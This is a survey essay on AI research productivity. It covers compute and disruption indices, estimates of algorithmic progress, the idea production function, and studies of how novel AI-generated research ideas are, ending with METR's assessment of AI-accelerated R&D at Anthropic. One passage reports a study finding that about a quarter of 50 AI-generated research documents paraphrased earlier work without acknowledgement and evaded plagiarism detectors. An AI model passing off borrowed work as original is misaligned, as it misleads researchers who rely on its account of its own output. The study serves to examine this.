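No published study appears to relate a paper's compute to its disruption index or novelty. Liang and colleagues calculated disruption scores for AI papers and collected the sizes of 173 notable models, but they did not compare the two, and their regressions don't adjust for compute. Industry and mixed teams have produced larger models than academic teams since 2010, and industry papers are also more disruptive on average. This weakly suggests that large-scale work is not less disruptive, but companies differ from universities in many other ways.

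Two groups have studied how compute relates to citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs each paper mentions, then multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number.

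Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported computing capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for year, conference, topic, team size and number of organisations, Chen and colleagues found that a paper with ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. Hardware explained only an additional 0.4% of the variation in rank. In a second ranking, based on OpenAlex's wider fields, the estimated advantage was 1.3 points, and the true value could be zero.

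*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly related to total computing speed. The median paper used four GPUs.

Both studies measure compute poorly. Chen and colleagues' data count eight GPUs the same whether a team used them for an afternoon or for three months. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and, for 140 papers, compared the published number of GPUs with the number the author reported. Authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Random errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker, so the true link between compute and citations is probably stronger than 3.5 points.

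Even a strong link between compute and citations would not settle whether work that needs more compute is less disruptive, because extra citations can raise a disruption score without any change in how much a paper displaces earlier work. This may happen with industry papers. On another measure, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much hardware was associated with about 19% more citations, which could by itself raise a score from 0.020 to about 0.023.

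### What a direct test would need

A direct test would take papers with known training compute, calculate each one's disruption index over the same citation window, and compare papers that differ in compute but match in year, topic and team type. Year matters because compute and reference lists both grew over time. Topic matters because some topics need more hardware than others, and the tools authors habitually cite also vary by topic. Team type matters because companies have more hardware than universities, and their papers already score differently. The papers should also have equally long reference lists, and researchers should repeat the comparison without n_r, so that extra citations alone can't produce a difference in scores.

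Epoch AI's 2022 dataset has estimates of training compute for more than 120 systems. But a system could qualify by having over 1,000 citations, so failures that used a lot of compute are mostly missing. From about 2015, a separate group of systems from large corporations used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others from the same year. This contrast is useful, but few academic systems could be matched with them. The data from Chen and colleagues include many ordinary papers, but they record hardware instead of the number of operations, and only papers from 2020 and 2021 will have five full years of citations by the end of 2026.

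The test would also need roughly 1,600 high-compute and 1,600 low-compute papers to detect a difference of five percentage points between the two groups, if half of all papers score above zero. With 60 in each group, about what Epoch AI's dataset could supply, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points.

A clear result would still not prove causation, because people with safer ideas may find it easier to get compute. For a better comparison, researchers could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed an allocation of time on a shared supercomputer, and score the papers each group went on to write for disruptiveness.

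### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs by choosing a level of performance and measuring how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose the least compute needed to train a model that scores 60% on some test was 10²⁴ operations in 2023 and 2 × 10²³ in 2024. Algorithmic progress that year was then fivefold.

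Most tests become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, their predicted scores are 83% and 93%. On one with D = 3, they are 20% and 41%, so the harder benchmark separates them better. Models that were both tested on a few of the same benchmarks can be compared with models from other years through this shared scale. It does assume that a single number can describe a model's abilities.

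Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, more than earlier work suggested. The best-known earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), was a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are even higher, including those in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

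| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | About 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Models on the shared scale | About 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later stages of training | About 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching a capability that already exists | Median 16-fold; about 20-fold expected over the next year (80% interval 2 to 200) |

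The last figure is high partly because developers who follow the leaders can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

The range is wide because outsiders seldom know how much compute a model took, and because the statistics rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in later stages of training.

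Kaplan, who works in industry, holds that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* provides some of the supporting data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

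These gains from reinforcement learning also took compute. Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most Claude models released in 2026 includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply points out that the largest models may have used more. Even so, it seems unlikely that Anthropic could have advanced the frontier several times at that scale without large improvements in methods or data.

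Neither kind of improvement requires a disruptive idea. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data probably explain much of the difference in efficiency. Developers now filter their training text, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data made for particular tasks. Such work may greatly improve a model without producing a citable paper.

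### Gains that grow with scale

Some measured gains may come from old inventions that work better in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular changes. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed for the same result. For most components, the difference in compute was less than twofold. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

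They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. To reach a modest level of text prediction, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gave these gains:

- From LSTMs to early Transformers: 352-fold.
- From a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling: 3.7-fold.
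- From everything that helps equally at all scales: 2.6-fold.

Together these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues do not account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate, but suggest that better data or errors in their extrapolation might explain it.

Suppose a company trains the same type of Transformer every year and only increases the compute, at the historical rate. Its algorithms would improve by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against ordinary Transformers. A high rate of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't prove that researchers are still finding new ideas, and it could continue for years while disruption fell.

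The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the theory with a different set of methods. The methods that depend on compute had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse, although they tend to be the most important for large models.

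Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how much the choice of scale can matter. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the apparent gain came from the growth in compute. Davidson guesses that companies make these comparisons every few months, before compute has grown much, in which case their internal figures are only slightly inflated. Estimates that span a decade, like the 22,000-fold one, could be inflated more.

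### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

People disagreed about compute and ideas before anyone had these measurements. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more and more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. If he is right, it is sensible for a field to settle on a few scalable methods, and a fall in disruption is a sign of success.

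Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. If so, consolidation would partly reflect which chips were available, and some good ideas would never be properly tested.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes that gained most from scale account for most of the progress they could explain, which supports Sutton's main point. The importance of data fits his view less well, because much of the recent improvement seems to come from people deciding what a model should learn from, which is a way of putting human knowledge back in. But generating data with other models and training by reinforcement learning are both general methods that use a lot of compute, so Sutton's view can accommodate a good part of this improvement.

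The evidence on Hooker's argument is mixed. The Transformer suited parallel chips, but it also beat the LSTM by a wide margin when Gundlach and colleagues compared them by operations rather than hours. Its advantage therefore did not come only from hardware, and it was already visible in small experiments. The compute-dependent methods in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* are also useful, but a researcher who tried them on a small machine would have had good reason to drop them.

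The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how best to scale Transformers. They accept that careful tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Tuning LSTMs at the scale of modern models would be very expensive, and few people have a reason to pay for it now that almost everyone uses Transformers.

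## Machine learning progress per unit of research effort

Estimates of algorithmic progress leave out how much work the progress took. When algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the average researcher contributed far more if 100 people produced the gain than if 10,000 did. Economists therefore divide the rate of progress by the research effort behind it to get research productivity. This ratio doesn't rely on citations, so missing reference lists and citation inflation can't distort it, but it has other measurement problems.

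*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort, for a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014 without slowing. But by the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved roughly every 13 years until large language models recently raised it, according to Lu and colleagues.

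Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" in these figures by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage. The result is the number of scientists the money could have hired, not a headcount. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money goes on equipment. By this measure, an AI company that buys more chips for the same staff has increased its research effort.

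### The idea production function

The usual model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, is an equation called the idea production function:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For machine learning it is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given performance halves.
- **R** is research effort.
- **δ** is a constant that depends on the units.
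- **λ** describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, for instance because people duplicate each other's work.
- **β** describes how much harder the next gain becomes as technology improves. If β is 0, the same effort brings the same percentage gain for ever. If β is positive, effort has to keep growing to sustain the pace.

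The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When technology and effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Forecasters care most about whether r is above 1, because if it is, AI systems that did their own research would speed up their own improvement.

Dividing both sides of the equation by R gives research productivity, δ × R^(λ−1) × A^(−β). It can fall because ideas are getting harder to find (β above 0) or because adding researchers makes each one less productive (λ below 1). The title of Bloom and colleagues' paper refers only to the first cause.

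Suppose algorithms become six times as efficient every year while research effort doubles every year.

| Year | Gain in efficiency | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6-fold | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 6-fold | 4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 6-fold | 8 | 1/8 |

Research productivity halves every year, although progress has not slowed. The returns to research effort are log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6, well above 1. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply even when returns are high.

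The fall in progress per unit of effort matters when effort stops growing. If λ is 1, then β is about 0.39, and freezing effort would cut the sixfold yearly gain to 3.9-fold in the first year, 2.4-fold in the second and 1.9-fold in the third. If λ is 0.5, β is about 0.19 and the first year's gain would be 4.7-fold. Both pairs of values fit the table equally well, so data from steady growth alone aren't enough to determine how much of the fall comes from harder ideas.

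The same arithmetic works for real industries. The magazine Asterisk and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) report the figures below, which come from Bloom and colleagues' data.

| | Yearly growth of technology | Yearly growth of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971 to 2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| US crop yields, 1969 to 2009 | 1.5% | 4.5% to 7.9% | 0.2 to 0.3 |
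| Whole US economy, 1948 to 2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.27 |

Research productivity fell at similar rates in all three cases, but the returns to effort (r) were about 20 times as high for chips as for the economy. Part of that gap depends on the choice of unit. Counting transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its area would halve the growth rate and lower r to 2.6.

### How well the equation fits the evidence

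Erdil and colleagues tested whether the American data support the equation. Technology and the number of effective researchers both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 66 yearly observations give about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent ones would. They estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Their estimate of the ratio λ/β was more precise, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but only after they assumed that research has some positive effect.

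Without that assumption, they could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort has no effect on productivity growth. Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect, so the economy-wide measure of effort is probably a poor one. If so, the estimate of how much harder ideas have become is also in doubt.

### People and compute in computer vision

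Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation on machine learning progress covered 93 benchmarks, and Besiroglu then studied how much of such progress comes from people and how much from compute. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used 136 models from 2012 to 2021 that classify images or locate objects in them. They measured each model's improvement over the baselines that other papers of the time used, on a scale where going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network to predict the citations and publication venues of 49,251 papers from their authors' records, with each team reduced to a single number.

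In the pooled data, teams with twice the compute progressed 11% to 13% faster, and teams with twice the skill progressed 21% to 23% faster. These estimates imply that a company should spend 34% to 37% of its research budget on computing. Separate estimates for image classification and object detection range from 29% to 44%. In most American science and engineering, capital equipment takes less than 20% of the research budget. Counting only researchers therefore misses a large and fast-growing part of the effort in AI.

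Doubling both inputs would speed up progress by 34% to 39%, so progress per unit of effort would fall by about a third even if ideas were no harder to find. But these estimates compare teams that published in the same year. A gain that looks small for one team could be larger for the field, because everyone can use the result. The method also absorbs the existing level of technology into an adjustment for each year, so it cannot estimate β. The measure of skill depends on citations, so it has some of the problems that economists' methods otherwise avoid.

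### Returns to research on software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r directly for software. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated continually since 2013, they estimated r at 0.83, treating a gain of about 99 points in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as equivalent to halving the compute needed. Their estimates ran from 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and from 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default value of about 1.25 for software, based on this work, and allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β. The evidence is compatible with values of r on either side of 1.

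Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of r for language models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. They assume that research effort also triples every year, so r is log 3 / log 3, or 1.

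The assumption about effort is reasonable. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a third of research spending goes to people and two-thirds to chips, and staff grow 2.5-fold, the weighted average is almost exactly threefold. The overall result is much more sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

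| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Small models only, from the work of Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

In every row, research productivity falls by two-thirds a year, roughly ten times as fast as the 7% a year for chips. AI companies have increased their effort much faster than chipmakers did, and progress has also been faster, so this doesn't mean that AI is running out of ideas ten times as fast.

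The last three rows may also include gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to older methods working better in larger training runs. Crediting current researchers with all of these gains would overstate their productivity.

### Counting the effort

Erdil and colleagues also warn that a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR rose 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 49% a year. If they are used to measure research effort, and algorithms improve threefold a year, r is about 2.8 instead of 1. Submissions are a crude measure because they leave out compute and most company work. But staff numbers at a few companies are also too narrow, because those companies use methods invented elsewhere.

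Company data would help, but little is public. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much companies spend running AI models to assist research. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Converting spending into effort is also harder than in Clancy's example, because wages rise while the price of compute falls quickly.

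Secrecy also affects the estimate of progress. An unpublished method still counts if it improves a model that outsiders can test, which is an advantage over citation data. But outsiders also need to know how much compute the model took to calculate efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues regard the estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. If outsiders overestimate the compute, they will underestimate algorithmic progress and make research look less productive than it is.

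### Tests that run out of room

Progress on a benchmark also slows when models approach the maximum score. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that AI spending grew from $52 billion in 2021 to $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. By these figures, progress per dollar fell by a factor of about 21, which the paper treats as a sign of diminishing returns.

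Much of that decline comes from how the test measures progress. On the scale that Besiroglu and colleagues used, going from 90% to 95% is nearly as large an improvement as going from 80% to 90%, though it adds only half as many points. Any large test also has some questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, which puts a perfect score out of reach. The spending figures come mostly from firms that track investment, such as PitchBook, and probably include a lot of spending on things other than research.

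Nearly half of a set of 60 language-model benchmarks have saturated, older ones more often. The shared scale that Ho and colleagues built reduces this problem, but any estimate of research productivity that relies on a single ageing benchmark will eventually show a decline, even if the supply of ideas does not fall.

### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling research productivity is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new, which economists call the burden of knowledge. If this burden is growing, researchers should make their first contribution later in life, specialise more narrowly, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work.

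AI papers show two of these signs. In a sample of 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, published up to 2023, the average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose. They rose faster in 1,422 prominent arXiv preprints from 2012 onwards. The pattern resembles earlier findings for leading mathematics and economics journals.

Both signs have other explanations. Researchers under pressure to publish more may add their names to each other's papers, and large training runs need engineers as well as people with ideas. Reference lists have grown across science, not just in AI. The sample is also incomplete, with only 48 early NeurIPS papers, although the proceedings of the first meeting alone held 90. Nobody has checked in these data whether AI researchers publish their first paper later or specialise more. Those measures would be better evidence because citing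 habits can't affect them.

Deep learning may also have reduced how much new researchers had to learn for a while. Someone who entered the field in 2015 could learn a few recent methods and skip decades of work on hand-designed features for recognising images. By this account, a disruptive idea makes the next ideas easier to find because researchers no longer need to know what it replaced.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

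Clancy found broad agreement that, with few exceptions, sustaining a constant percentage gain in a technology has taken more and more research effort. The dispute is over whether that means ideas are harder to find.

One objection is that the result depends on measuring progress as a percentage. US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Yields started at about 100 bushels, so growth slowed from 1.5% to about 1% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by Bloom and colleagues' standard, but it did not change when measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* applies the same objection to chips. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that doubling the density again takes more people than the first doubling did.

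For AI, the percentage reduction in training compute is probably still a more useful measure than the absolute reduction, because a method that halves the compute needed lets a company with a fixed budget train a model as if it had twice as many chips. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the absolute saving came in the first year or two, because there was little left to save afterwards.

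Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that much of progress consists of creating new kinds of technology, not improving old ones. Breeders may struggle to produce faster horses, but this no longer matters once people have cars. Bloom and colleagues responded with broader measures, such as the years of life that medical research saves across successive types of treatment, and still found a decline in research productivity. Similarly, studies of image recognition leave out the fact that machine learning has since produced systems that write software.

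The strongest counter-evidence comes from patents. In a 2025 working paper that Asterisk describes, Teresa Fort and colleagues found that the average American firm's patents per dollar of research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though with enough variation that the true change could be zero. Breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, had tripled. This measure is closer to disruption than most economic measures are. Asterisk attributes slow economic growth to better firms no longer taking market share from worse ones as readily, so good ideas spread less.

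Erdil and colleagues point out that patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because changes in the law can change how many patents companies file. New vocabulary, such as that of computing, could also make patents from its early years look like breakthroughs. Weak competition also explains less in machine learning. It can't account for falling research productivity when efficiency is the measure, because the compute needed to reach a test score doesn't depend on whether a method sells well.

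*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it likely that research gets harder in AI as it does in other fields, but leaves open whether this is already slowing AI progress. On the evidence here, progress per unit of effort has fallen, because effort has grown several-fold a year and progress has not sped up as much. It is unknown how much of the decline comes from research getting harder and how much from crowding and rapid hiring.

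### Why productivity and disruption can part ways

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five measures of research productivity and finds that they don't move together. It also mentions a suggestion that the decline economists have measured reflects technology becoming less disruptive rather than research becoming less efficient. In AI, though, disruptiveness and research efficiency can easily move in opposite directions.

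Disruption scores can rise while research productivity falls. After 2012, funding and the number of researchers in deep learning grew rapidly. If effort grew tenfold and progress only threefold, productivity fell by 70%. Newcomers also cited recent papers without citing the older work those papers built on, which raises disruption scores.

Once a field has settled on a good method, research can be productive without being disruptive. Chinchilla scaling, for example, brought an estimated 3.7-fold gain in efficiency but left the Transformer in place. A run of such refinements could bring large gains for little effort, but later papers would cite them alongside the Transformer paper, so they would count as consolidating. If compute is cheap and experiments are easy to run, this may be the most productive time in a field's history.

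Lu and colleagues point to the variety of ideas available to combine, which the economic models leave out. In those models, the rate of discovery depends on research spending and perhaps on the level of technology. Two fields with the same efficiency and effort would therefore have the same predicted progress, even if researchers in one pursued a dozen rival approaches and those in the other all worked on a single design.

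## How novel research done by AI systems is

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the variety of approaches in the field will depend partly on what they propose. Papers written by AI systems are still too recent for citations to show whether they extend existing lines of work or open new ones. Researchers have mostly asked experts to rate the novelty of ideas without telling them where the ideas came from. An idea rated as highly novel would not necessarily displace existing work, since in science as a whole more novel papers tend to be less disruptive.

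### Expert ratings of ideas and research questions

In 2024 Si and colleagues published a blind comparison of AI and human ideas that involved more than 100 language-processing researchers. The raters judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but less feasible. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarizes a follow-up study in which the AI ideas scored significantly lower than the human ones once researchers had carried them out. An idea can look novel because it is unlikely to work and so nobody has tried it. Newer models are more capable than those in both studies, so the gaps may have changed.

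Later experiments are larger but often leave out human ideas. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 double-blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists, each between two AI proposals for the same problem. The AI systems saw only the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a published paper, and had to propose a new method from them. GPT-5.1 ranked first or second on every quality, including novelty. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1,099.5 to 1,276.5 points when it ran inside AI-Researcher, a program that organises a model's work on a research problem. At that gap, the stronger system should win about 73% of comparisons. Every other such program made DeepSeek V3.2 worse.

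Two experts who judged the same pair for novelty agreed only 54% of the time, but the overall ranking hardly changed when the team left out half of the experts. The ranking shows which AI systems experts prefer, not how those systems compare with human researchers, and the models in it are no longer the strongest.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions, rather than full ideas, from AI and people. They reconstructed 1,434 questions pursued in 746 recent computer science papers, then gave language models the background literature for each question and had every model write five of its own. Other language models rated the AI's questions as more novel, while human experts preferred the questions from the papers.

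The scoring rule explains part of the language models' preference. An AI system won if the best of its five questions beat the single human one. If all six questions were equally good and no scores tied, that would happen five times in six. But the human questions came from published papers among the most-cited 10% in their subfields, so an average researcher's questions might have done worse.

The experts also found that many of the AI's questions were narrow or stayed close to a single background paper, dataset or measurement. This is fairly direct evidence that AI systems tend to extend existing work. But in both experiments, the literature came from the references of a finished human paper, so the task favored extending existing work. A person had also already decided which earlier works belonged together, and that choice can be the most original part of a new direction.

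### Language models as judges of novelty

Expert ratings are slow to collect, so many developers have language models judge ideas instead. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested several models on 1,381 ideas that experts had already rated. The models' written reasons closely resembled the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 language models, the best of which matched experts on overall quality 73% of the time. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026) reported that small changes to the prompt altered the accuracy of six language-model judges, especially when some of the ideas came from an AI system.

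GPT-6 Astra has made part of this evidence out of date. In *InsightPro* (November 2026), three experts scored 72 anonymised ideas on six qualities. The ideas covered 12 subject areas and came from six research systems, all running on Astra. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, with Astra's at 0.59, and with those of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43. With only 72 ideas, these figures could be off by 0.1 or more, but Astra seems to judge AI ideas about as well as one more expert would. On soundness, however, Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

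All 72 ideas came from AI, so the test could not show whether Astra wrongly prefers AI ideas to human ones, as Sinhahajari and colleagues found earlier judges did.

### Copied work and repeated ideas

An expert can also rate an idea as novel because its source is unfamiliar. In *Ideation Arena*, the raters relied only on the supplied literature and their own knowledge. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged 12 of the documents (24%) to be paraphrases of earlier work or to borrow significantly from it, and the original researchers confirmed these cases. None of the 12 documents acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching deliberately disguised copying.

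The 24% estimate comes from 50 documents, so the true rate could be between about 14% and 37%. The experiment had no human comparison group, and experts who searched 50 human papers as thoroughly would probably find some borrowing too. It tested models from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current models, which might copy less or in ways that are harder to detect.

Ratings of single ideas also don't measure how much a model repeats itself. Suppose a laboratory asks one model for 1,000 ideas and gets variations on 30. An expert who sees ten of them may find each one novel, but the laboratory has only 30 directions to pursue. Competitors using the same model may get the same 30. A thousand human researchers also copy one another, but they differ in training and reading.

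Few studies directly measure how novel AI-generated research is. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) examined the diversity of generated research directions, and also had ten people with postgraduate degrees each rate one idea from each of four sources on a five-point scale. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, then with ten ratings per source, the averages for two sources would have to differ by almost a full point to be distinguishable from chance. Settling the question would require collecting thousands of ideas from one model, counting how many were really different, and doing the same for a comparable group of people.

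### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The experiments on ideas don't measure how much AI contributes to research inside the companies that build it. METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of that question. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw data on the stages of training, the compute used in each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to METR's account, which is quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI.

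METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. That score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

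When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli replied that training compute is only part of the picture. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. Counting this extra compute separately, Tadepalli put AI's own share at less than half. If the 0.9 by which progress has sped up is simply split according to these shares, AI accounts for about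 0.7 on METR's estimate and less than 0.45 on Tadepalli's.

None of these figures measures novelty. A company could double its pace on benchmarks just by refining its existing methods faster and more often. METR's result is therefore evidence about the rate of progress, and would be the same whether Claude had proposed new research directions or only run experiments that people designed.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of worthwhile research directions at Anthropic could have appeared as one. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR looked for such a shortage or how closely.

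### Research without a clear answer

Two weeks later, METR tested public models on some tasks closer to choosing a research direction, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

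The models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps a test can meet METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use.

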